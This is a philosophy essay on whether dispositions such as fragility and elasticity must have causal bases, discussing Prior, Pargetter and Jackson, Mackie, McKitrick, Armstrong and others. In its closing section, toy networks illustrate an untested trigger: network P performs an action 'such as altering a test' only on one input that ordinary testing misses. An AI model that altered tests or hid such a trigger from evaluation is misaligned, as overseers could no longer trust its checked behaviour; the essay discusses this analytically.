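A critic of the 1982 argument can still accept its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers readers to Hauska's *In defence of causal bases* (2008) for a criticism of the argument, but Hauska maintains there that all dispositions have causal bases. Hauska is concerned with Lewis's definition, which requires a basis and therefore seems to have trouble with "baseless" dispositions. On Hauska's view there are none, so the definition can safely refer to a basis in every case. The dispute is over whether determinism and the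 conditional are enough to establish that every disposition has a causal basis.

They are not enough by themselves, but the argument can be repaired. The repaired version leads to an intrinsic basis, which is more than Prior and colleagues claimed, so it leaves out dispositions such as vulnerability that depend on an object's surroundings. It also applies only where the four added premises are true:

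1. Our world is deterministic, and it contains a glass that is fragile at time *t*. (Supposition)
2. If a glass is fragile at *t*, it breaks at *t* + δ in all the closest worlds where someone knocks it at *t* and nothing interferes. (Premise)
3. Those worlds obey our laws from just before the hammer makes contact, so the laws and the state of the world at that moment guarantee the break. (From 1 and 2, with Lewis's choice of closest worlds)
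4. When the laws and an earlier state of the world guarantee a disposition's manifestation, that state includes a causally sufficient condition that operates to produce it. (Added premise)
5. Besides the blow and the surroundings, this condition includes an intrinsic property of the glass. (Added premise)
6. Just before contact, the glass in those worlds has the same intrinsic properties as the glass in our world. (Added premise)
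7. The blow would not give the glass a property it needs in order to break, or take one away, except through the process of breaking it. (Added premise)
8. So the glass in our world has an intrinsic property that, together with the blow and the surroundings, would be causally sufficient for the break and would operate to produce it. This property is the causal basis of its fragility. (From 3 to 7)

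## Does the argument survive if the world is chancy?

The repaired argument covers only deterministic worlds. For worlds where the laws leave some outcomes to chance, Prior and colleagues relied on their answer to a proposed counterexample about two rubber bands, which Stamets sets out.

Band A and band B are alike in every causally relevant respect. Whenever someone stretches A, it returns to its original length, but B never does. So A seems elastic and B does not. If A's elasticity had a causal basis, that basis would be a causally relevant property, so B would have it too. The basis and a stretch together are enough to make a band return to its original length, so B would also return when stretched. It doesn't, so A's elasticity apparently has no causal basis.

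Determinism would rule such bands out, which is why the example belongs to the second half of the argument.

### The reply

Prior and colleagues answer that the two bands have the same dispositions after all. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A and B are alike in every causally relevant respect but behave differently. (Supposition)
2. So the laws that govern them are irreducibly probabilistic, which means that they fix only the chance that a stretched band will return. (From 1)
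3. So if A is elastic, its elasticity is a probabilistic disposition, a certain chance of returning when stretched. (From 2)
4. Because there is no relevant difference between the bands, B's past results are as relevant as A's own to A's chance of returning next time, and the same is true the other way round. (From 1)
5. So A and B have the same chance of returning. (From 4)
6. So A has no disposition that B lacks. (From 3 and 5)

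Stamets adds that A presumably counts as elastic only if its chance of returning exceeds some threshold. If both bands have the same chance, either both are elastic or neither is.

The argument needs step 3 because the conditional from the deterministic argument no longer works. If A might return and might not, then it returns in some of the closest worlds where someone stretches it and not in others, so it is false that A would return if someone stretched it. It can still be true that A would then have a chance *p* of returning.

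### Two hundred stretches

Suppose someone stretches each band 100 times, and A returns every time while B never does. Pooling the results gives 100 returns in 200 stretches, so the estimated chance of returning is 0.5 for each band.

A standard rule for learning from frequencies gives the same answer. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (Huttegger 2016) traces the rule to W. E. Johnson and Rudolf Carnap. If an outcome has occurred *k* times in *n* trials, the rule sets its probability on the next trial at (*k* + α) / (*n* + *s*), where α is a weight assigned to that outcome in advance and *s* is the sum of the weights for all the outcomes. With a weight of 1 for each of the two outcomes, the pooled results give 101/202, or 0.5. Applied to each band separately, the rule gives 101/102 for A and 1/102 for B, or about 0.99 and 0.01. The predicted probability therefore depends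 heavily on whether the results should be pooled.

If both bands have a chance of 0.5 and the stretches are independent, the probability of this exact record is 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 in 10⁶¹. That low probability alone is no reason to reject the hypothesis, because every exact sequence of 200 results has the same probability, including an ordinary-looking mixture. Whether to reject it depends on how probable the record would be under other hypotheses.

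If A is certain to return and B is certain not to, the record has a probability of 1, but someone might object that nobody would have thought of this hypothesis before seeing the results. A fairer comparison leaves the chances open and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. If each band has its own unknown chance, the probability that A returns 100 times out of 100 is 1/101, and so is the probability that B fails 100 times out of 100. The whole record then has a probability of 1/10,201. If the bands share a single unknown chance, that probability is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶². The record is therefore about 2 × 10⁵⁷ times more probable if the chances are separate. Someone who began by thinking a shared chance a million times more likely would still end up almost certain that the chances differ.

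Patterns within a single series can have a similar effect. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a coin whose first 20 tosses alternate between heads and tails. Schwarz would expect the alternation to continue, because the sequence doesn't look random, even though a fair coin could produce it.

In practice, anyone who got these results with rubber bands would look for a hidden difference. Suppose they found that B's rubber had perished and that this lowered its chance of returning. The bands would then differ in a causally relevant respect, so they would no longer be a counterexample. The condition of the rubber would probably be part of the causal basis of A's elasticity.

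The statistics support the hypothesis that the bands have different chances, but they cannot show that the bands also differ in some hidden property. The record is equally probable whether a hidden property makes the chances differ or the bands differ only in their chances.

Prior and colleagues can ignore the record because the example stipulates that there is no relevant difference. Lewis describes a similar case in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, in which someone is certain that a coin is fair although it has landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses and its duplicates have landed heads about 90% of the time. It may be unreasonable to stay certain, but anyone who does should still be 50% confident of heads. The record is also possible if both bands have a chance of 0.5, since, as Lewis points out, any frequency might occur when the chance is neither 0 nor 1.

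A critic can also stipulate that A's chance of returning is 1, that B's is 0, and that nothing else about them differs. The record is then no longer improbable, so the counterexample works again. To rule out this version, Prior and colleagues have to show that things otherwise alike must have the same chances.

### Chance and belief

The reply seems to involve two kinds of probability, chance and degree of belief. Chance is a feature of the world; as Lewis explains, a radioactive atom has a certain chance of decaying within the year, whatever anyone believes about it. A degree of belief is how strongly someone expects the decay. Prior and colleagues write of deciding what chance to "give" band A, and Stamets takes this to mean a degree of belief, since we cannot simply assign chances to things. Step 4 would then be about what an observer should expect, while step 5 is about the bands.

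The degree to which someone should expect an outcome can differ from the chance of that outcome. Suppose a drawer contains a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, and someone takes them out without looking. That person should expect heads to degree 0.5 for each coin, but the chance of heads is 1 for one coin and 0 for the other.

Statisticians who follow Bruno de Finetti call a series of results exchangeable for someone if rearranging the results makes no difference to the probability that person gives the series. Pooling the 200 stretches treats them as exchangeable, so that it doesn't matter which results came from which band. According to Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, de Finetti used exchangeability to express a person's information, not a physical property of the series. Huttegger adds that de Finetti regarded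 it as a personal judgement, not a requirement of rationality. For two coins that seem similar but can be told apart, de Finetti let the results for one somewhat influence predictions for the other without pooling them completely. Someone who has watched A return 100 times and B fail 100 times has an obvious reason not to pool the two bands' results.

"Give" could also mean "estimate". Physicists estimate the chance that an atom of tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen, will decay within a year by counting how many other tritium atoms decay. This estimates a real chance, so it doesn't confuse chance with degree of belief. But the estimate is good only because all tritium atoms have the same chance of decaying. Likewise, B's record can count for as much as A's only if the two bands have the same chance, so step 4 assumes what step 5 is supposed to establish.

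The argument would be better if it left out the records and relied directly on the similarity of the bands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* describes a suitable premise, the stable trial principle: if two trials in the same world are precisely similar in all respects, their outcomes have the same chances. The principle holds on nearly all theories of chance, including de Finetti's, which does without real chances. With this premise, step 5 follows from step 1 without mentioning what an observer should expect.

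The difficulty is what to include in "all respects". If a band's chance of returning is one of the respects, then two bands with different chances are not precisely similar, and the principle does not apply to them. If the respects exclude chances and dispositions, the principle does apply, but it then rules out by assumption what the critic describes, a difference in disposition without any underlying difference. Prior and colleagues cannot justify excluding dispositions by arguing that dispositions cause nothing, because they derive that claim partly from the causal thesis.

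### Mackie's two glasses

J. L. Mackie had described such a difference ten years earlier, in *Truth, Probability, and Paradox* (1972). Two glasses, *a* and *b*, are alike in all their intrinsic features. Someone knocks each hard in the same way, and *a* breaks but *b* does not. Mackie adds that this would have happened whenever anyone had knocked them. Hoffman quotes the case and tries to answer it in *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?*

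That addition makes the glasses a harder case than the rubber bands for Prior and colleagues, who can treat the bands' different records as luck. The glasses would have behaved differently on every occasion, so luck does not explain the difference. Mackie concludes that *a* has a minimal disposition to break, meaning one it does not have in virtue of any other property.

Hoffman defends the thesis that, necessarily, a physical object has each of its dispositions in virtue of some intrinsic characteristic. The defence covers only surefire dispositions and relies on the idea that each involves a law of nature. Normally the law is general, for example that anything with a certain characteristic breaks when knocked hard. But some philosophers allow laws that name a particular object. Suppose glasses *a* and *b* have the same structure, and it is a law that *a* breaks if it has that structure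 and is knocked hard, but there is no such law about *b*. By Hoffman's definition, *a* is then fragile in virtue of its structure, even though *b* is not fragile.

Hoffman argues that Mackie cannot avoid such laws. If *a* is disposed to break, some law guarantees that it will. A general law about *a*'s intrinsic features would also apply to *b*, so the law must name *a*. Mackie's case is therefore possible only if laws can name particular objects, and if they can, *a*'s disposition has a basis.

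Mackie could change the case so that *a* would stay fragile no matter how anyone altered its structure. Hoffman replies that *a* would then be fragile in virtue of the property of being identical with *a*, which *b* lacks. Hoffman admits that this property may seem peculiar, but thinks it is no more peculiar than the case itself.

Even if this saves Hoffman's thesis, it does little for the causal thesis. Everything is identical with itself, so a basis of this kind is always available, and we learn nothing about what makes *a* break from knowing that it has one. Hoffman distinguishes a characteristic that explains a law by describing a causal mechanism from one that, together with the law, merely entails that the object has the disposition. Hoffman's thesis requires only the second. A causal basis has to help produce the breaking, and being identical with *a* doesn't seem to do that.

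Laws that name objects would also undermine the reply to the rubber band example. If a law can apply to one glass and not to its duplicate, another law could give band A a chance of 1 and band B a chance of 0. The stable trial principle would then be false, unless being identical with A counts as one of the respects in which trials must be similar. If it does count, no trial of A would be precisely similar to a trial of B, so the principle could not show that the two bands have the same chance. Defenders of the 1982 argument therefore do better to insist that laws are general and to reject Mackie's case as impossible. Hoffman notes that many philosophers would do so.

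Mackie describes two other glasses that are intrinsically alike but were made by different processes. The difference in their pasts directly causes one to break and the other to survive. Hoffman answers that both have the same disposition to break when struck *if made by the first method*. Glass *b*, which was made by the other method, can never meet that condition because its past cannot change. Hoffman's answer is consistent, but it makes the thesis too easy to defend. Someone could similarly say that the two rubber bands share a disposition to return when stretched *if identical with A*.

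### From equal chances to a causal basis

If the reply to the rubber-band example works, it removes one counterexample without establishing that every disposition in a chancy world has a causal basis. Stamets accepts that if probabilistic laws govern the bands, something about the bands presumably helps to explain their chances. But he objects that Prior and colleagues never argue that this something is a causal basis.

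The earlier comparison between the glass and the steel mug suggests how they might have argued. If the stable trial principle is true and laws are general, then in a chancy world an object's intrinsic state *I*, its surroundings *E* and the stimulus *S* determine the chance of an outcome, though not the outcome itself, so that *p* = *f*(*I*, *E*, *S*). A tritium atom has some chance of decaying within a year, while an ordinary hydrogen atom in the same surroundings has none, as far as physicists know. The atoms must therefore differ internally, and they do, since the tritium nucleus contains two neutrons and the ordinary one contains none.

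Stamets suggests that radioactive decay might refute the causal thesis, because if decay is spontaneous, nothing causes it or makes it certain. But Stamets overlooks half of the 1982 definition, which requires the basis of a probabilistic disposition to be sufficient only for the chance of the outcome. The structure of the nucleus seems to meet that requirement, but whether it is *causally* sufficient remains doubtful. The laws might fix an atom's chance of decay, given its nucleus, without the nucleus causing that chance, just as determinism can guarantee that an event happens without guaranteeing that it has a cause.

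There may also be chances in deterministic worlds. In *Deterministic Chance*, Eagle (2011) reports that most philosophers probably think chances other than 0 and 1 require indeterminism, but argues that some deterministic theories may allow them. If Eagle is right, a coin in a deterministic world could have a probabilistic disposition to land heads, and a language model that samples its outputs using a deterministic random-number program could have probabilistic dispositions too. The first half of the 1982 argument would then show, at best, that each landing has a cause, and the coin's chance of landing heads would still need a basis.

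As McKitrick points out, Prior and colleagues never consider worlds in which some events have no causes. In step 2 of their reply, they assume that if determinism fails, the laws are probabilistic, though a world might have neither kind of law. But if no laws governed the bands, A's 100 returns could be a coincidence, and a defender of the argument could reasonably deny that A was disposed to return.

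That answer is not available if there are laws but no causes. Suppose a law gives every particle a one-half chance of vanishing within the next hour, whatever its properties and surroundings. When a particle vanishes, nothing seems to have caused it to. Yet each particle has a definite chance of vanishing, which is all that Prior and colleagues require for a probabilistic disposition in the rubber band case. The argument from tritium does not apply, because it needs a particle with a different chance for comparison, and here all the particles have the same chance. For the same reason, the stable trial principle does not rule out such a world.

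## Could a disposition be its own basis, or have none?

Suppose again that a law gives every particle a one-half chance of vanishing within the hour, whatever else is true of it. A defender of the causal thesis can still say that a particle's disposition to vanish is its own causal basis. The 1982 definition permits this, because it doesn't require the basis to differ from the disposition.

The idea that a disposition could be its own basis may sound like the explanation Molière mocked in *Le Malade imaginaire*, where a character says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Chemists can give a better explanation, since opium contains morphine, which binds to receptors in the brain. But some dispositions might have no further basis. McKitrick points out that a disposition that was its own basis would not have to explain itself, but only to cause its manifestation,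 as any basis does.

McKitrick calls a disposition bare if it has no causal basis distinct from itself. A disposition is therefore bare if it has no basis at all or if its only basis is itself. The causal thesis rules out only the first kind. To show that bare dispositions are impossible, Prior and colleagues also need the distinctness thesis, that a disposition is never identical to its causal basis.

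It may not be enough for the basis to be a different property from the disposition. Being a fragile glass is a different property from being fragile, because eggshells are fragile too. But nothing can be a fragile glass without being fragile, so being a fragile glass doesn't explain what makes a glass fragile. McKitrick therefore doesn't count two properties as distinct if having one entails having the other. On this usage, a disposition could be bare even if it had a basis that was not identical to it.

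### Three arguments for distinctness

One argument against identifying a disposition with its basis is that different things can have different bases for the same disposition. Suppose that molecular bonding α makes a window pane fragile and crystalline structure β makes an old shellac record fragile. If fragility were identical to both α and β, then α and β would be identical to each other, which they are not.

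McKitrick replies that this shows only that fragility is not identical to its basis in panes and records. Some other object might be barely fragile, meaning that it has no further property that would make it break, and fragility would then be its own basis in that object. Similarly, if a woman owns three restaurants and employs cooks in two of them, it doesn't follow that she isn't the cook in the third.

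This reply is logically sound, but it assumes that fragility is the kind of property that could cause a glass to break. Prior and Jackson later defended a view on which it is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they took a disposition to be the second-order property of having some other property that plays a certain causal role. If fragility is the property of having some property that causes breaking, and the only candidate for that second property is fragility itself, then the account is circular and identifies nothing that could cause the glass to break. Anyone who believes in bare dispositions should therefore deny that those dispositions are second-order properties.

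Another argument for distinctness adapts the work of the philosopher Saul Kripke. Kripke held that certain terms, including proper names, refer to the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists. If two such terms refer to the same thing, they could not have referred to different things, so a true identity statement that uses them is necessarily true. Prior and colleagues apply this to a disposition that has only one basis in our world, which for the sake of argument we can suppose is true of fragility:

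1. If fragility is identical to α, it is identical to α in every possible world. (Premise)
2. Fragility could have had a different basis. (Premise)
3. So in some possible world there are fragile objects without α. (From 2)
4. So in that world fragility is not identical to α. (From 3)
5. So fragility is not identical to α in any world, including ours. (From 1 and 4)

A similar argument might seem to show that heat isn't the motion of molecules, since we can imagine a world in which some other substance makes things feel hot. Kripke answered that this substance would only feel like heat, because the feeling is not what makes something heat. In a passage quoted by Bucknell (2015) in the thesis *Dispositions*, Prior and colleagues argue that fragility is different because breaking when knocked is what makes something fragile, so anything that would break if knocked is fragile, whatever its structure.

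Bucknell objects that this relies on the simple conditional, which finks and masks refute. Prior and colleagues had noticed a related problem. They imagined a cup of toughened glass that a demon will shatter with lightning if anyone knocks it over. They deny that the cup is fragile, even though it would break if knocked, because being struck by lightning is the wrong way to break. Bucknell takes them to concede that an object can seem fragile without being fragile. When we think we are imagining fragile objects without α, we may be imagining objects that only seem fragile.

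This objection is not very persuasive. Objects without α could break in the ordinary way, with no demon nearby, and it would be odd to deny that they are fragile. Eggshells and wine glasses, for example, are both fragile but have different structures.

A better objection, from McKitrick, is that step 3 does not follow from step 2. If α might not have been the basis of fragility, there could be a fragile object in which α does not cause breaking, but it does not follow that such an object could lack α. Suppose that negative charge is a disposition and is its own basis in our world. In another world, some complicated structure might make negatively charged objects repel each other. Charge would not be its own basis there, but every negatively charged object would still have negative charge. This reply defends the claim that a disposition can be its own basis, but not the claim that fragility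 is a particular kind of bonding, because some actual fragile things lack that bonding.

Prior and colleagues also argue that one property of an object can swamp another. Suppose every fragile object has the property α, but some objects with α are not fragile because they also have an internal structure that cancels α's effect. Since an object can have α without being fragile, α is not fragility.

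McKitrick answers that it depends on what *S* does. If *S* works like supports inside a glass, it only masks the glass's fragility, and the glass has both α and the disposition. If the object isn't fragile, then α and a blow are not sufficient for breaking, so by the 1982 definition α was never the whole basis. It is hard to make sense of swamping for a bare disposition. If someone added strengthening material to an object whose fragility was bare, the fragility would be gone and no basis would remain in the object.

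These arguments all depend on our being able to identify the basis separately from the disposition, as we can with bonding and fragility. They therefore make a good case that a glass's fragility is distinct from its bonding, but a much weaker case that charge has a basis other than itself. Prior and colleagues cannot strengthen the case by appealing to the impotence thesis, because they derive that thesis partly from the distinctness thesis.

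### Armstrong's identity theory

David Armstrong accepted that dispositions have causal bases but thought that each disposition is identical to its basis. On this view, to call something brittle is to say that it has whatever property plays a certain causal role. If scientists discover that a particular microstructure plays that role, they have discovered what brittleness is. In the same way, if "the thief" means whoever took the money, and the butler took it, then the butler is the thief.

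The theory is attractive because it lets dispositions cause things. If fragility is the bonding, and the bonding helps to break the glass, then fragility helps to break the glass. It also avoids having two properties where one would do. In *The Identity Theory*, Paterson (2021) sets out an argument for it based on the principle that properties with exactly the same causal role are the same property. A rubber band's elasticity makes it spring back after stretching, and so do its polymer chains. If being elastic and having those chains contribute exactly the same effects, they are the same property.

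The difficulty is that a metal rod can be elastic because of its atomic lattice, and having a lattice is not the same property as having polymer chains. Armstrong and Stephen Mumford both retreated to the claim that each instance of a disposition is identical to an instance of its basis. On this view, this band's elasticity is its having polymer chains and that rod's elasticity is its having a lattice, but elasticity in general is identical to neither property.

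Paterson argues that the retreat fails because a single object can have two complete bases for one disposition at once. J. L. Mackie gave the example of a cloth that absorbs water both into its fibres and into the spaces between them. Paterson uses a vial that contains two poisons, each enough to kill. If the vial's deadliness is identical to its containing the first poison, and also to its containing the second, then containing the first is identical to containing the second, which is the same contradiction as before but within one vial.

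Paterson imagines a case that counts against a natural response, which is to identify the vial's deadliness with its containing both poisons. Jones is immune to the first poison and Smith to the second, and each drinks from the vial and dies. If the vial's deadliness is its containing both poisons, and its deadliness helped to kill Jones, then both poisons helped to kill Jones, even though the first had no effect on Jones.

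An identity theorist might instead say that the vial has two deadly dispositions, one for each poison. Paterson replies with the example of a vial containing several strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that all produce the same toxin. Different antibiotics stop different strains, but the strains all cause the same illness, so if we tell dispositions apart by their manifestations, the vial has only one deadly disposition. The theorist could distinguish dispositions more finely. But then the theorist could have said from the start that rubber and metal have two different kinds of elasticity, and would have had no reason to retreat to instances.

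Paterson is sympathetic to dividing elasticity up, so the criticism is of the retreat rather than of every identity theory. But if we divide it up, we can no longer say that the band and the rod have the same disposition, although both spring back when stretched, and this similarity is the reason we have the word "elastic". Whoever is right about identity, the two-poison case also shows that someone who finds and removes a complete basis for a disposition may not have removed the disposition, since the object may have another basis for it.

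Bucknell describes a different defense of the distinctness thesis for instances, by Bradley Rives. Suppose someone replaces a few of a vase's atoms with exactly similar ones. According to Rives, the vase keeps the same instance of fragility but not the same instance of molecular bonding, so the two instances cannot be identical. Bucknell objects that a vase can survive the loss of some of its properties, so the survival of the vase doesn't show that its instance of fragility survived. Rives also argues that the instance of fragility is the same because it has the same causal powers. But he agrees with Prior and colleagues that dispositions cause nothing, so fragility has no causal powers to compare. Paterson's vial example supports the same conclusion better, since it doesn't require deciding when one instance of a property has replaced another.

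### Particles without parts

The best candidates for bare dispositions come from physics. A negatively charged particle repels other negatively charged particles and attracts positively charged ones, and it is hard to say what negative charge is without mentioning this behaviour. It seems just as hard to say what spin is without mentioning how a particle responds to a magnetic field. Experiments have found no parts in electrons or quarks, so no known internal structure explains their charge as bonding explains the fragility of a glass. George Molnar and Mumford concluded that these dispositions have no basis distinct from themselves.

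Pruss (2010), in *Mumford's "Ungrounded Argument"*, sets out Mumford's version in four premises:

1. Some subatomic particles are simple, meaning that they have no parts.
2. A simple thing has nothing at a lower level, neither components nor properties.
3. Every property of a subatomic particle is a disposition.
4. Only a component or property at a lower level of its bearer can ground a disposition.

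If the argument is sound, the dispositions of simple particles have no ground. Such bare dispositions would be extremely common, since every atom contains electrons.

Pruss objects that premise 3 is false as it stands. A proton consists of two up quarks and one down quark, and consisting of quarks is not a disposition. Mumford could restrict the premise to simple particles, which is all the argument needs, but Pruss doubts even the restricted version.

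Neil Williams makes a more basic objection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a particle's lack of parts shows only that its charge isn't grounded in the properties of parts. The charge might still depend on some categorical property of the whole particle. Physicists describe particles entirely by their dispositions, but Williams thinks this is because they study particles by bombarding them and watching how they react. This method could reveal only dispositions, even if the particles had other properties too. Bucknell similarly argues that physicists' use of dispositional words like "charge" does not show that the properties they describe are purely dispositional.

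Williams's objection shows that Mumford's argument is inconclusive, but gives us little idea of what the hidden property could be. On the view of categorical properties associated with Lewis, we can say almost nothing about the nature of a fundamental one except that it is itself and not some other property. The same property could have gone with quite different behaviour under different laws. If someone tells us that electrons repel each other because they have such a property, we learn hardly more than we did from the dormitive virtue. Williams thinks there are good metaphysical reasons to believe in categorical properties anyway, but these reasons do not come from physics.

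Physics therefore does not settle whether charge is bare. This is a bigger problem for Prior and colleagues than for their critics, because Prior and colleagues claimed to show that no disposition could be bare. To support that claim, they need an argument that applies to electrons as well as to glasses.

A particle's disposition might also depend on something outside the particle. Bauer (2010) argues that some dispositions have no causal basis in further properties, and calls them pure. According to Bauer, some pure dispositions are self-grounded and others are grounded in something external, such as the Higgs field, which extends through all of space and gives many fundamental particles their mass. If Bauer is right about mass, a particle without internal structure can still have a disposition grounded in something outside it. Such a ground would not be a basis in the particle unless the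 particle's relation to the field counted as one of its properties, and we have already seen that counting such relations makes a basis too easy to find.

### What makes the conditional true?

Armstrong rejected bare dispositions because he held that, for every true statement that could have been false, something in the world makes it true. For example, a sugar lump that nobody ever puts in water would still dissolve if someone did. Ordinarily, we can say that the way the lump's molecules hold together makes this conditional true. If the lump's solubility were bare, no such structure would make it true.

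McKitrick answers that the lump's solubility makes the conditional true. If solubility is a real property of the lump, it is as much a part of the actual world as the lump's shape. Armstrong would not accept this, because he thought such a property would have to involve, as part of its nature, an event that may never happen. But a believer in bare dispositions can reply, as Bucknell does about dispositions generally, that the lump is soluble now and only its dissolving is conditional. Without a further restriction on what can make a statement true, Armstrong's principle does not exclude bare dispositions.

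Michael Smith and Daniel Stoljar tried to supply a more precise argument, which McKitrick reconstructs. It uses the account of conditionals in terms of closest worlds. Compare three worlds:

- our world, where the lump stays dry
- *w*₁, where someone puts the lump in water and it dissolves
- *w*₂, where someone puts the lump in water and it doesn't dissolve.

If the lump would dissolve in water, *w*₁ must be more similar to our world than *w*₂ is. This is easy to explain if the lump has an ordinary basis. In *w*₁ it has the same structure as in our world and obeys the same laws, whereas in *w*₂ either the structure or the laws must be different. But Smith and Stoljar argue that if the lump's solubility is bare, no intrinsic feature of the worlds explains why ours is more similar to *w*₁. The similarity would be a brute fact, which they think is impossible, since two things can be more alike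 than two others only because of what those things are like.

McKitrick offers several replies. One is to deny that having a disposition is equivalent to the truth of a conditional, which finks and masks already give us some reason to do. Another is to deny that a brute disposition must lead to a brute conditional, since a brute truth can entail one that isn't brute. Suppose astronomers name "Neptune" whatever disturbs the orbit of Uranus. Perhaps nothing further makes it true that Neptune is Neptune. Given how the name was introduced, it follows that Neptune disturbs the orbit of Uranus, but many facts about the solar system make that second statement true.

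The most direct reply is that the similarity consists in the lump's being soluble in our world and in *w*₁, but not in *w*₂. Smith and Stoljar reject this answer because they want the similarity to rest on features that are not dispositional. As McKitrick points out, to require this is to assume that dispositions need a basis in something else, which is what they were trying to prove. She seems to be right. Their argument may strengthen the doubts of someone who already finds bare dispositions mysterious, but it gives no independent reason to think them impossible.

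### Does the basis leave the disposition anything to do?

Prior and colleagues' argument for the impotence thesis combines the other two theses with a further principle. Applied to a glass with molecular bonding *B*, it goes like this:

1. *B* is the causal basis of the glass's fragility. (From the causal thesis)
2. *B* is not identical to fragility. (From the distinctness thesis)
3. *B* and the blow are sufficient for the glass to break. (From the definition of a causal basis)
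4. If some set of properties is sufficient for an effect, no other property causes the effect. (The exclusion principle)
5. So fragility does not cause the glass to break. (From 1 to 4)

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson say that once the basis has explained the breaking, "there is nothing left for any other properties of the object to do" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

The conclusion is more surprising when we apply it to people. If cowardice is a disposition, it never makes anyone run away, and if beliefs and desires are dispositions, they never cause actions. The same is true of an AI system's goals, if those are dispositions.

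The thesis also creates a difficulty for its defenders. The definition of a causal basis allows one disposition to be the basis of another, but if no disposition causes anything, every basis must be some other kind of property. If the philosopher Simon Blackburn is right that science finds only dispositions "all the way down", then science never finds the cause of anything. Prior and colleagues must therefore accept the hidden properties that Williams believes in, and hold that those properties do all the causing.

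McKitrick rejects the exclusion principle. Its appeal comes from cases like two assassins who fire at once, where each shot would have been fatal. Such coincidences happen, but it would be bizarre if every event had two separate causes of this kind. McKitrick replies that a glass's bonding and its fragility are closely related properties of one object, not two events that happen to coincide, and that it isn't strange for one object to have several related properties that are each sufficient for an effect.

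Suppose a scale gives a signal whenever a parcel weighs more than 20 pounds, and someone puts a 21-pound parcel on it. By the exclusion principle, weighing 21 pounds and weighing more than 20 pounds can't both have caused the signal. McKitrick thinks both did. It would be strange to say that weighing more than 20 pounds made no difference to a scale designed to detect that.

Still, not every property entailed by a cause is also a cause. A 21-pound parcel also weighs less than 30 pounds, but that did not trigger the scale, since many parcels under 30 pounds would not trigger it. Fragility is more like weighing more than 20 pounds. If the glass had been fragile because of some other structure, the same blow would still have broken it, and if it had not been fragile, it would have survived.

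An important difference between the two cases is that we can say what it is to weigh more than 20 pounds without mentioning scales, but we can't say what fragility is without mentioning breaking. "It broke because it was fragile" may therefore seem as empty as the explanation of opium's effects in Molière. Some philosophers, including Jackson in later work, have argued that a disposition is too closely connected with its manifestation to cause it, because the connection between a cause and its effect is never necessary.

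McKitrick points out that we often describe causes by their effects. Sunburn is by definition the result of too much sun, but the sun still causes it. Kistler, in *The Material Mind*, adds that the connection between a disposition and its manifestation isn't strictly necessary. Opium is disposed to put people to sleep, but someone who takes it with enough caffeine may stay awake. So whether opium puts someone to sleep on a given night depends on the circumstances, and can't follow from the meaning of "dormitive" alone.

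Jonathan Schaffer also attacks the exclusion principle. When a large rock breaks a window, each half of the rock might have been enough to break it. If so, the breaking had two sufficient causes, and this happens whenever a cause is bigger than it needs to be. Prior and colleagues admit that their argument assumes an event cannot have two operative sufficient conditions, but Schaffer's example suggests that events often do. The halves of a rock are separate in a way that fragility and bonding are not, but the example still shows that the assumption needs a defence.

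The impotence thesis therefore seems doubtful, though the two sides are closer than they may appear. Jackson accepts that fragility is relevant to the breaking in a broad sense. If we hear that a glass broke because it was fragile, we learn that the breaking was due to the nature of the glass rather than to something peculiar about the blow. McKitrick thinks that this kind of relevance is not enough and that fragility also makes a difference to what happens, but she admits that nobody has a satisfactory account of what it is for a property to be a cause. The causal thesis doesn't depend on settling this, because a glass can have a causal basis for its fragility whether or not its fragility also helps to break it.

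### Ordinary objects

The argument from physics applies only to things without parts. A glass has parts, and their properties and arrangement can be the basis of its fragility. The bonds in the glass depend on the charges of its electrons and nuclei, so the glass is fragile because of something other than its fragility, even if charge is a bare disposition.

Philosophers who disagree about the dispositions of electrons can therefore agree about those of glasses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely agree that at least some dispositions have distinct causal bases. Kistler describes a similar consensus between Armstrong, on one side, and Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, on the other. Both sides assume that the dispositions of large objects are in principle reducible to the microscopic properties of their parts. They disagree about whether a disposition is identical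 to those properties, and so shares their causal power, or is distinct from them and has no causal power. Kistler holds that such a disposition is distinct from its basis but can still cause things.

Having parts does not logically guarantee that an object's dispositions have a causal basis. Nothing in McKitrick's account rules out a possible glass that has as many parts as ours but is fragile without a causal basis. The main reason to expect a basis in an ordinary object is that investigators have often found one, such as the potassium chlorate that makes safety matches flammable or the polymer chains that make rubber elastic. That record is good evidence that the dispositions of other composite objects, including trained networks, have bases too, but this is a weaker claim than the causal thesis, which was supposed to hold for every possible disposition.

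## Which premises hold when the bearer is a trained network?

Engineers specify every operation a trained network performs, so we can check each premise of the repaired argument instead of relying on the record of bases that investigators have found in other objects. If the network is small enough, we can do this by hand.

### Three small networks

Suppose network P takes two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each of which is 0 or 1. It computes *h* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), where max means the larger of the two values, and then *y* = 2*h* − 1. If *y* is greater than 0, it performs some action, such as altering a test. Network Q computes the same *h* but uses *y* = 0·*h* − 1. Network R uses *h* = max(0, 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 2) and *y* = *h* − 1.

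| Input | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | *h* = 0, *y* = −1 | *h* = 0, *y* = −1 | *h* = 0, *y* = −1 |
| (0, 1) | *h* = 0, *y* = −1 | *h* = 0, *y* = −1 | *h* = 0, *y* = −1 |
| (1, 0) | *h* = 0, *y* = −1 | *h* = 0, *y* = −1 | *h* = 0, *y* = −1 |
| (1, 1) | *h* = 1, *y* = 1, acts | *h* = 1, *y* = −1 | *h* = 2, *y* = 1, acts |

P acts only when both inputs are 1, and Q never acts. Someone who tried every input except (1, 1) would get the same results from P and Q, yet the two have different dispositions, like two glasses with the same uneventful history. If the same program runs both networks, the difference must lie in their weights. Here only the weight that multiplies *h* differs. It is 2 in P and 0 in Q.

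R has different weights from P but behaves in the same way. Its *h* is always twice P's, and its weight on *h* is half P's, so the two networks give the same *y* for any inputs, including numbers other than 0 and 1.

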